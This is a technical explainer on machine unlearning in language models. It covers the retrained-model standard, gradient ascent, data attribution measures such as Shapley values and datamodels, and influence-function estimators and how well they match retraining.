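# Data attribution as an objective for unlearning in language models, and the use of classifiers to approximate it

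## What does it mean to remove training data from a language model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numerical weights in small steps so that the model gives higher probability to the training text. Every example changes the same weights, so the model has no separate entry for each document that an engineer could delete.

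Requests to remove training data come from several sources. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", and California has a comparable privacy law. Copyright holders object to unlicensed use of their work, and developers may want to remove harmful or outdated material. Retraining the model without the data would satisfy all of these requests, but GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and nobody will retrain a model of that scale for every request.

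Data attribution, a field related to unlearning, studies how much a model's output depends on particular training data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to unlearning with a method called DareU, which trains a model until its answers no longer look attributable to the data to be removed. Whether this counts as removing the data depends on the definition of removal.

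### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the training data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. Running the same training procedure on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which unlearning tries to match with a fraction of the compute. The retrained model still answers questions about the forget set, some of them well, using what it learned from the retain set and its general command of language.

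Strictly speaking, there is no single retrained model. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Fixing the random choices does not remove all the variation. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes how software picks the fastest routine for the hardware at run time. That choice changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

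The target is therefore a distribution of models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a definition modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what an algorithm's output reveals about any one person's data. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-close to retraining if, for every set B of possible models,

P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in B) + δ,

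and the same inequality holds the other way round. With ε = δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, and the unlearning is exact. For neural networks the only known exact methods involve retraining, either of the whole model or of those parts of a composite model that saw the data. For the cheaper approximate methods nobody generally knows ε and δ, so researchers compare the behaviour of the unlearned model with that of a retrained one.

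### Why the weights alone cannot settle the matter

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that one cannot verify unlearning by checking whether training on the retain set could have produced the model's weights, because the same weights can be reachable with and without a given example.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, takes a small batch of examples at each step, computes for each example the change in the weights that would reduce the error, and applies the average. Quite different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose a developer has logged every intermediate set of weights and the batch that led to the next. For each batch that contains the unwanted example, the developer searches for another batch that lacks it and yields almost the same step, and substitutes it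 in the log. The altered log describes a training run that never used the example but ends at the weights the developer already had. If unlearning is defined only by the weights, the model has unlearned the example even though nobody changed the model.

The variance of a batch's average step shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size, so large batches from one source all move the weights in nearly the same direction. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that a developer who can choose b freely and draw unlimited new data can extend almost any dataset into one whose training log could also have come from entirely different data, within any error tolerance above zero. The proof is strongest for large batches, where each example supplies only 1/b of the step and there is little of its influence to remove. In a small experiment with an early type of image classifier trained on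 handwritten digits, suitably large batches left the weights after a substitute step only about 0.000001 from the logged ones in Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

Suliman and colleagues compared errors this small with the rounding noise of an honest recomputation and found that the errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who reran the logged steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a theoretical analysis of the same substitution, reports consistent results. This reply weakens the claim that a developer could cheat an audit today, but it doesn't help an outsider who sees only the final weights and has no log to rerun. As Thudi and colleagues concluded, unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and it cannot be proved from the model alone.

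### Several data owners and two test sets

Lu and colleagues study a case in which a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on data from several owners. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, specialised collection, and here each part of the collection is labelled by owner. Some owners later withdraw, and their combined data becomes the forget set. A healthcare firm that fine-tunes a public model on private patient data would be in this position.

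Retraining here means going back to the pretrained model and fine-tuning it again without the withdrawn data. This is practical enough for experiments to use as the standard. Retraining Llama2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on the smaller of the two test sets took about 20 minutes on one processor. A developer who has to remove pretraining data has no retrained model readily available for comparison.

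The smaller set is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. GPT-4 wrote the authors' biographies from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors are invented, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors. TOFU also includes questions about real authors and world facts to test whether unlearning damages other knowledge (100 and 117 questions respectively, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), a later unlearning paper). Lu and colleagues remove 10% of TOFU, or 400 questions, but do not state how they divide the 200 authors among data owners.

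Their other set holds 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from the arXiv repository, in 20 subject categories, and the model's task is to complete the text. Each category is treated as an owner, and the forget set is the last category, again 400 samples. The abstracts average 223 tokens (words or pieces of words), almost four times the length of the TOFU items. They are also real and public, so the pretraining data may already have included some of them, and retraining in this setting would not remove that earlier exposure.

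### How close is close?

Lu and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall to compare an answer with a reference. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. Maini and colleagues used it as a stand-in for accuracy that tolerates slight differences in phrasing.

ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that reappear in order, can be well above zero even when the answer is wrong. One TOFU question asks which book by the fictional author Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The reference answer names "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle". The retrained model, which was not trained on this answer, repeats the wording of the question and makes up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". Its answer still reproduces 14 of the reference's 38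 words in order, a recall of 0.37. Over the whole forget set, the retrained model averages 0.381 and the original model 0.908. A successful unlearning method should therefore score near 0.381, and a score of zero would suggest that something else had gone wrong.

The Tug-of-War score combines three such comparisons. Zhao and colleagues defined it for image classifiers as

ToW = (1 − |a_u(F) − a_r(F)|) · (1 − |a_u(R) − a_r(R)|) · (1 − |a_u(T) − a_r(T)|),

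where a_u and a_r are the accuracies of the unlearned and the retrained model, and F, R and T are the forget, retain and test sets. A perfect match gives 1. Because the terms multiply, a large gap on any one set drags the whole score down. Lu and colleagues keep the formula and put ROUGE-L recall in the place of accuracy. The arXiv collection has no test set, so there they drop the third factor, and scores from the two collections are not on the same scale.

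The original model, with nothing removed, already scores 0.455 on TOFU because it matches the retrained model almost perfectly on everything except the forget set. Zero is therefore not a useful reference point. A method that scores below 0.455 leaves the original model further from the retrained one than it was at the start.

### Gradient ascent and two objections to it

The simplest approximate method falls well below it. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which for a question q with reference answer y* is −log π(y* | q), where π is the probability the model assigns. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. It adjusts the weights θ to solve

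min over θ of the average of log π(y* | q) over the forget set.

On TOFU this takes about 31 seconds, and it wrecks the model. Recall drops to 0.000 on the forget set, 0.001 on the retain set and 0.000 on the test set, where the retrained model has 0.381, 0.917 and 0.818. The Tug-of-War score is

(1 − 0.381)(1 − 0.916)(1 − 0.818) ≈ 0.009.

On the arXiv abstracts the damage is smaller. Recall on the forget set falls to 0.197, close to the retrained model's 0.172, but recall on the retain set falls to 0.283, compared with 0.908. Lu and colleagues report a score of 0.439 here, but the two-factor formula gives at most about 0.375 from their printed averages, so the arXiv scores warrant some caution.

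Lu and colleagues first object that a model can satisfy the objective by producing incoherent text. The objective only lowers the probability of the reference answer. It doesn't specify which answer should become likely instead, and because a logarithm has no lower bound, it always rewards lowering that probability further. In their TOFU test, the gradient-ascent model answered every forget question with gibberish, typically one word repeated, while the retrained model produced none. They tried four learning rates and ran a full pass over the forget set, so a gentler run that stopped early might do less harm, but the objective doesn't specify when to stop.

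Likelihoods also illustrate the point. For the Sullivan question, the original model's log likelihood is −0.007 for its own answer, −0.998 for the retrained model's answer and −1.501, the lowest, for a gibberish string of repeated "keen". The illustration is loose, because these figures compare three answers under one unchanged model, whereas gradient ascent changes the model to lower the likelihood of a fixed answer. The number of gibberish answers is better evidence. Gradient difference, a known remedy for incoherence, adds ordinary training on retain data to gradient ascent. It produced no gibberish in the same test, but its recall on the retain set still fell to 0.601.

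The other, more fundamental objection is that even a method that kept the text fluent would need a target likelihood for each forget example, and no single value suits them all. Lu and colleagues plotted the retrained model's log likelihoods for the forget answers in TOFU and found that they varied widely. An answer that the retain set makes easy to predict should stay likely after removal, while an arbitrary invented fact should not. When they added 400 paraphrases of forget examples to the retain set, the retrained model's recall on the forget set rose from 0.381 to 0.559. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers: if a model has not memorised an example, leaving it out of training hardly changes the model's prediction, so unlearning it should require almost no change. Finding the right target for each example directly would take the retraining that unlearning is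 meant to avoid.

The order of training matters as well. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two linear models that have learned from the same datasets in opposite orders and so differ slightly in their weights, by Δ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget examples and the step size. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forget examples by a factor greater than one, so the two models' predictions drift apart exponentially and cannot both stay near one retrained model. It is fair to reply that each training order has its own retrained counterpart. But those counterparts are a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, so with enough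 steps at least one of them still misses.

The effect also appears early in real language models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four datasets in four different orders, then applied gradient ascent to the dataset that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when that dataset came first in training and by only 2.9 when it came last. The proof covers gradient ascent in linear models, and the experiments cover methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. Neither covers methods that also use the retain set, such as gradient difference and DareU.

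## What does it mean for training data to influence an output?

How likely a model should be to give a forget answer after unlearning depends on how much the forget set contributed to that answer. Most definitions used in data attribution compare a model trained with certain data to a model trained without it. They differ in which models they compare, so a developer who has to remove one owner's data can reach quite different conclusions depending on the definition.

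### Leaving data out

Let D be the full training data, and let V(S) be a number that describes the behaviour of a model trained on a part S of it, such as the probability it assigns to a particular answer. The leave-one-out influence of a training example z is

I(z) = V(D) − V(D \ {z}).

From this number a developer can tell what would happen if one example disappeared and everything else stayed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that the definition extends directly to a group G:

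I(G) = V(D) − V(D \ G).

When G is the forget set, V(D \ G) is the value for the retrained model, so the group influence is exactly the difference that unlearning has to remove. In TOFU, the forget set's influence on recall was 0.908 − 0.381 = 0.527.

The result depends on what V measures. If removing some data halves the probability of an answer but leaves it the most likely one, the data has a large influence on the probability and none on the printed answer. The result also depends on the rest of the training data.

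### Two owners with the same fact

Suppose that owners A and B each supply the same fact, that nobody else does, and that either copy is enough for the model to learn it. Let V be 1 if the model answers a question about the fact correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the training data stays in place throughout, so only four cases matter:

V(neither) = 0, V(A) = 1, V(B) = 1, V(A and B) = 1.

The influence of A alone is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the influence of B alone. The influence of both together is 1 − 0 = 1. A developer could truthfully tell either owner that withdrawing alone would change nothing, but if both withdraw, the model loses the fact.

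It seems odd to give both owners a zero when the model could only have learned the fact from them. The Shapley value avoids this. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply it to training data as a possible basis for paying the people who supply it. They require that a source which never changes performance, whatever else is in the training set, gets nothing, and that two sources which always contribute equally get the same. They also require that when performance is a sum of separate scores, the value of a source is the sum of its values for those scores. Only one formula meets these conditions, up to a constant factor:

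φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|).

Here n is the number of sources, the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain source i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The factor 1/n makes the values of all sources add up to V(D) − V(∅), the total gain from training on them.

Equivalently, if the sources join the training set one at a time in random order, a source's Shapley value is the average change in V when it joins. In the example, whichever owner joins first raises V from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each owner comes first half the time, so each gets ½. This is a sensible share of the credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of one owner withdrawing, which would leave V at 1.

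If A withdraws, a model retrained without A's data still learns the fact from B, so perfectly removing A's data leaves the answer unchanged. A developer who kept training the model until it could no longer answer would remove more than retraining does, and would damage knowledge that B never asked anyone to remove. The paraphrase experiment by Lu and colleagues showed a milder effect of this overlap, since the retrained model recovered more of the forget answers when the retain set contained rewordings of them.

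Duplicates are common in real training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They also found that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text ten times less often. Additional copies evidently have an effect, so the claim that "either copy is enough" is a simplification.

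*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment showing that a model can produce an output even when every close textual match has been removed from its training data.

The researchers collected passages that a language model continued word for word when given the opening. They deleted every training sequence that shared a set number of consecutive words with those passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the passages verbatim. The experiment doesn't show where these completions came from, because the filter doesn't catch paraphrases and some text is predictable without any particular source. It does show that an exact match between an output and a document doesn't prove the model trained on that document.

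### Regression on many random training sets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, replace the comparison of a few chosen training sets with a regression over a great many random ones. They fix an input x, draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each subset and record its output on x. Then they fit

g(S) = w₀ + Σ w_j · 1[z_j ∈ S],

where 1[z_j ∈ S] is 1 if example z_j is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The regression uses no information about what the examples contain. The weight w_j estimates how much including z_j changes the output on average, and the whole function, called a datamodel, predicts the output for training sets that nobody has tried.

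For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. The output was the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions and the actual average outputs had a correlation above 0.99. Datamodels also helped to find small groups of training images with a large joint influence. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 selected training images, or 0.4% of the total, made the classifier misclassify the image.

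A linear function cannot represent the two owners' shared fact exactly. If each copy is present in half of the training sets, independently of the other, the best linear fit is ¼ + ½a + ½b, where a and b are 1 when A's and B's copies are present. It predicts 1¼ with both copies and ¾ with one, but the true value is 1 in both cases. The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. If each copy is present with probability p, its weight is 1 − p, because each copy matters only when the other is absent. Ilyas and colleagues trained on subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and found that the most useful size varied with the setting.

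In the opposite case, the model can infer a fact only by combining two pieces of information. Suppose A's data gives an author's birthplace, B's data gives the country that town is in, and the question is which country the author was born in. Now V is 1 only when both are present, and the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Either copy is enough | Both pieces are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of A alone | 0 | 1 |
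| Influence of B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Influence of A and B together | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each owner | ½ | ½ |
| Datamodel weight of each, p = ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Datamodel weight of each, p = ¾ | ¼ | ¾ |

The Shapley value is ½ in both columns, although removing A changes nothing in one and destroys the answer in the other, so knowing that an owner's share is ½ isn't enough to predict the effect of withdrawing their data. Datamodel weights from larger subsets come closer to the effect of a single withdrawal because those subsets are more like the full training set.

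### From examples to owners

The table also shows why adding up the influences of a group's members does not give the influence of the group. The group influence is 1 for both duplicates and complementary pieces, but the members' influences sum to 0 for duplicates and 2 for complementary pieces. An owner's data usually contains both. In TOFU, for instance, a fact such as a father's profession can come up in several of the 20 questions about one author. Removing a single question might then have little effect, while removing all 20 takes the author out of the training data.

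For this reason, an owner's dataset has to count as one unit. Ghorbani and Zou used medical records from 22 British health centres to train models that predict cancer diagnoses, and they valued each centre's records as a whole. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, so adding its records tended to make the predictions worse. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the negative value.

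*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) likewise allows either single data points or whole sources as the players, and the choice changes the result. Suppose A repeats the shared fact in three examples and B has it in one. If the examples are the players, each gets ¼, so A gets ¾ in total, whereas A and B get ½ each if the owners are the players. An owner could therefore raise their share by submitting the same text several times when examples are the players.

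Treating owners as units reduces the number of possible training sets, but an exact Shapley value for the arXiv test set, which has 20 owners and thus 2²⁰ subsets, would still take more than a million fine-tuning runs. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders and stop adding sources once the gains become small. Influence functions, which estimate influence from gradients without retraining, can be inaccurate for groups because they rely on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the estimates still correlated well with the true effects on real datasets, even where the errors were large, but showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

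### Training is noisy

So far V(D) has been a single number. But the difference between two training runs on the same data can easily exceed the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference between distributions:

DistInf(z) = Δ(P_D, P_{D \ z}),

where P_S is the distribution of the measurement over repeated training runs on S, and Δ is some way of comparing two distributions. One choice is the difference between their means. Another is the change in variance, and a third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

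These choices can lead to different examples being ranked as most influential. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, and that point was the most influential by Wasserstein distance.

Suppose a model learns the two owners' shared fact in 90% of runs with one copy and in 99% with two. The mean influence of A is then 0.09 instead of 0, and its Shapley value is ½(0.90 + 0.09) = 0.495. Removing one copy makes a small difference on average, but in most individual runs the answer still doesn't change.

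Small effects take many runs to detect. If removing an example shifts the mean by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a developer needs about 800 models trained with the example and 800 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. Earlier researchers had found almost no correlation between estimated and actual leave-one-out effects and concluded that the estimates were poor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the low correlation to noise. In another version of *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, they show that the correlation is close to zero for individual models but clear after averaging over random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

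Even with a fixed seed, removing one example can shift later examples into different batches, and small changes early in training can lead to a very different final model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that seemed to harm an image classifier. Accuracy improved more on average when they chose the images by their mean estimated effect over ten models than when they chose them separately for each seed.

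The distributional definition fits the standard for unlearning, which is also a distribution of models. Under this definition, the forget set's influence is the distance between the distribution of models trained with it and the distribution of models trained without it. If the unlearned models match the retrained ones in average recall but vary more or less than they do, part of that distance remains.

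### Causing an answer and resembling it

The definitions so far all concern causes, but in everyday use, attributing a statement to a source often means only that the source supports it, as in a citation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source contributive if training on it helped produce the output, and corroborative if its content supports the output. A source can corroborate an output by matching it exactly, validly paraphrasing it, or logically implying it.

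Their running example is the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", which a model answers with "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page that appeared after the model's training corroborates the answer but cannot have caused it. The shared fact is an example within the training data, since A's copy supports the answer word for word but has zero leave-one-out influence.

A source can also contribute to an output without corroborating it. Suppose a set of geography questions never mentions the Moon but teaches the model to answer with a number and a unit. Without that set, the model might reply "At least 3,000 kilometers" instead of "3,475 kilometers", so the questions helped cause the precise answer although they contain no evidence for it. Worledge and colleagues would say this changes the output's meaning, but a switch to "3,475,000 meters" does not. A measure based on loss could detect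 an influence in both cases.

The two senses also pick out different examples at scale. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of facts that a model with eight billion weights had produced. Its gradient-based method was best at finding examples that influenced the model's predictions, but BM25, a standard search formula based on matching words, was better at finding passages that state the fact. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

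*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven language models. Scores from gradients had almost no rank correlation with scores from text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Neither kind of score measures influence directly, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong, but it does mean that embedding similarity is a poor substitute for gradient-based estimates.

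Resemblance is still some evidence of causation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training images with the largest positive datamodel weights tended to look like the test image and belong to its class, even though the regression did not use the images. The evidence is harder to interpret for language models. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that influence estimates based on a single test example often favour texts with similar wording over texts that shaped the behaviour. If so, a high influence score for a similar text may partly reflect this bias.

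For unlearning, the most important difference is that corroboration doesn't depend on the model. As Worledge and colleagues point out, if another model produced the same output, the same sources would corroborate it. Lu and colleagues define their attribution score in causal terms, as the extent or likelihood that an owner's dataset influences a response, and argue that it should be close to zero after perfect unlearning. That is true of causal influence, because the retrained model wasn't trained on the owner's data. But the attribution classifier they use in practice takes only the text of the response as input, so it can detect only resemblance. If A withdraws and the retrained model gives the same answer from B's copy, the classifier gives A the same score as before, even though A had no causal influence on that answer.

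## How is influence estimated without retraining, and how accurate are the estimates?

Estimating which training data caused an answer requires more than the answer's text. Gradient-based methods also use the model's weights and the training data to predict what retraining would do. The best known is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017.

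### Reweighting one example

Let the training loss be the average over N examples,

R(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ_i(θ),

and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now reduce the weight of example k by a small amount ε:

R_ε(θ) = R(θ) − ε · ℓ_k(θ).

At ε = 0 the example counts fully, and at ε = 1/N it is gone. Let θ_ε be the weights that minimise R_ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ_ε) − ε · ∇ℓ_k(θ_ε) = 0.

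This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ_ε/dε − ∇ℓ_k(θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ_ε/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The estimate assumes that the weights keep moving at this rate all the way to ε = 1/N. For any measurement m of the model, such as its loss on a test question, the predicted effect of removing example k is then

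m(without k) − m(with k) ≈ (1/N) · ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*).

The gradient ∇ℓ_k gives the direction in which the weights would move without the example. The inverse Hessian determines how far they would go before the remaining data stopped them, and ∇m converts that movement into a change in the measurement. (The leave-one-out influence defined earlier is the same difference with the opposite sign.)

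Three numbers are enough to try this out. Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, and training fits it to 2, 4 and 12 with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each. The best θ is the mean, 6. The second derivative of every term is 1, so H = 1, and the gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6. The estimate of θ after removing 12 is

6 + ⅓ · 1 · (−6) = 4.

The true answer is the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3. The estimate moves θ in the right direction but only two-thirds of the way, because it uses the curvature of the loss with 12 still included. Without 12, the loss has two terms instead of three, so its curvature falls from 1 to ⅔ and the same pull moves θ by 3 instead of 2.

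For the mean of N numbers, the estimated effect of removing one number is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so the error hardly matters for one example in 4,000. For a group, the estimate is the true change multiplied by the fraction of the data that remains. It would be 90% of the true change if 10% of the data were removed, as in the TOFU experiments. Errors can be much larger for a language model, which is very different from a mean.

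The estimate for a group is also the sum of the estimates for its members. For the two owners who supplied the same fact, this sum is close to zero and misses the effect of removing both copies.

### What breaks in a language model

The derivation assumes weights that minimise the training loss exactly, but developers stop training a language model long before that. The loss is also not convex. It has many minima, and at the final weights it may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Inverting the Hessian then means dividing by numbers close to zero or negative. The Hessian is also enormous, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights.

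Damping partly fixes the bad curvature. It adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so the calculation uses (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This keeps the result finite but also shrinks it. With λ = 1, the estimated mean after removing 12 would be 5 instead of 4. If λ is very large, the curvature no longer matters and the estimate is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Fisher or the Gauss–Newton matrix, related measures of curvature that are never negative.

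Some methods exploit the structure of the network to make the curvature matrix small enough to handle. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If these two vary independently, the layer's curvature matrix is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients, and inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of matrix entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues used a refined version called EK-FAC to study language models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC ignores how layers interact.

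TRAK, another method from 2023, shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to thousands and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix is then small enough to invert directly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) summarises TRAK as approximating the model's output with a linear function of the weights and calculating influence for that linear model.

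Neither shortcut corrects for the model not having reached an optimum. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* that scores from a model that isn't fully trained partly reflect what the base model learned before fine-tuning. They therefore calculate scores after every pass through the data, average them, and subtract the base model's score. They tested this by tracing made-up statements in a model's summaries to the training examples that contained such errors. The average AUC was 91.64%, meaning that one of these examples outranked an unrelated one about 92% of the time. This is a retrieval test, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict the effect of retraining.

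Wu and colleagues also leave out the Hessian, arguing that it has little effect on the scores. But Schoenegger and Roth found that scores from plain gradients had almost no rank correlation with scores that included the inverse Hessian. A simple regression could often still predict from the plain scores which of two documents the Hessian-based method would rank higher. However, they fitted the regression separately for each test item and allowed negative coefficients, so a completely reversed ranking would also count as predictable. The study measured only agreement between the rankings, so it doesn't show which is more accurate.

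### Following the training run

Other methods use the path that training took. TracIn, for example, starts from the observation that a training step of size η on example z changes the loss on a test item z′ by about −η ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ∇ℓ(z′). Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, write its score as a sum over saved versions of the model:

TracIn(z′, z) = Σ_t η_t · ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z′, θ_t).

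To save time, researchers often use only the final saved version of the model, which reduces TracIn to the dot product of two gradients. Even with many saved versions, TracIn counts only an example's immediate effect at each step, not how later training changes that effect.

Unrolled differentiation keeps track of it. Let r_t be the estimated change in the weights after t steps if example k had not been in the data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the update as

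r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/B) · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t),

where H_t is the curvature of the current batch, B is the batch size, and the last term appears only if example k is in that batch. The first term carries earlier effects forward, and the curvature can make them fade or grow.

In the example with three numbers, one step of size ½ from θ = 0 using all three brings θ to 3. Without 12, and with the other two numbers keeping their weight of ⅓, the same step would end at 1. Unrolling gives the exact change, −2. The influence function, applied at θ = 3 as if training had finished, gives ⅓ · (3 − 12) = −3 and predicts 0. If training continues, both estimates settle at −2 and predict 4. Unrolling therefore corrects for unfinished training but still extrapolates linearly.

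Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this convergence that doesn't require a convex loss. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The result also requires curvature that is either zero or clearly above zero. The estimate diverges if training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A brief fine-tuning run may not be long enough for the limit to apply.

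*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. It works backwards through the training run from one test prediction, and a single pass gives that prediction's sensitivity to every training example. It fixes the initial model weights and the data order, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how an average new model would. It removes an example by setting that example's weight to zero, which leaves the other examples in their original batches.

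The method also requires smooth training, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the effect on the output. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, although Ilyas and Engstrom note that developers can often adapt them.

### Checking estimates against retraining

The usual test of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, which comes from the same research on random training sets as datamodels. Researchers draw m random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and record its output on a query. For each subset S_j, they also add up the estimated influences τ_i of the examples in it. The score for that query is

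LDS = rank correlation between [actual output on S_1, …, S_m] and [Σ τ_i over S_1, …, Σ τ_i over S_m],

and they average it over many queries. A score of 1 means that the estimates put the subsets in exactly the right order.

Estimates can rank the data correctly and still get the size of each effect wrong. Removing 2, 4 or 12 from the three numbers gives estimated means of 7⅓, 6⅔ and 4, while the true means are 8, 7 and 3. The rank correlation is 1, but every estimated change is a third too small. A developer who only wants to know which data matters most could accept these estimates, but they aren't accurate enough to show how likely an answer should be after unlearning.

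Noise limits how high the score can go. If the choice of data explains only half of the variance in a model's output and random differences between runs explain the rest, even perfect estimates reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.71 with single training runs. Khaddaj and colleagues' highest score on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was only about 0.21, which they attribute to both noise and the weakness of current estimators.

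With the noise removed, MAGIC scored close to perfect. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, on instructions and answers, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC's predicted test losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

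This is strong evidence that a linear estimate can work in a language model if the derivative is exact. But a random 1% of the data is quite unlike a data owner's contribution. In TOFU, a random 1% deletion has around a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of removing all 20 questions about a given author. The test therefore almost never removes every source of a fact together, which is when adding up separate influences is most likely to fail.

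### Tracing a fact to its documents

Another kind of test checks whether a method finds the documents that taught the model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on invented facts. In one task the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and in another it learned rules for sending objects to queues. They varied the number N of documents that taught each fact and measured what fraction of the N highest-scoring documents were among them.

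On the function task with one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK fell below 10% and EK-FAC to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions brought TRAK close to zero at every N. On the queue task, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. BM25, the word-matching formula, did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

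Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, then

gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)].

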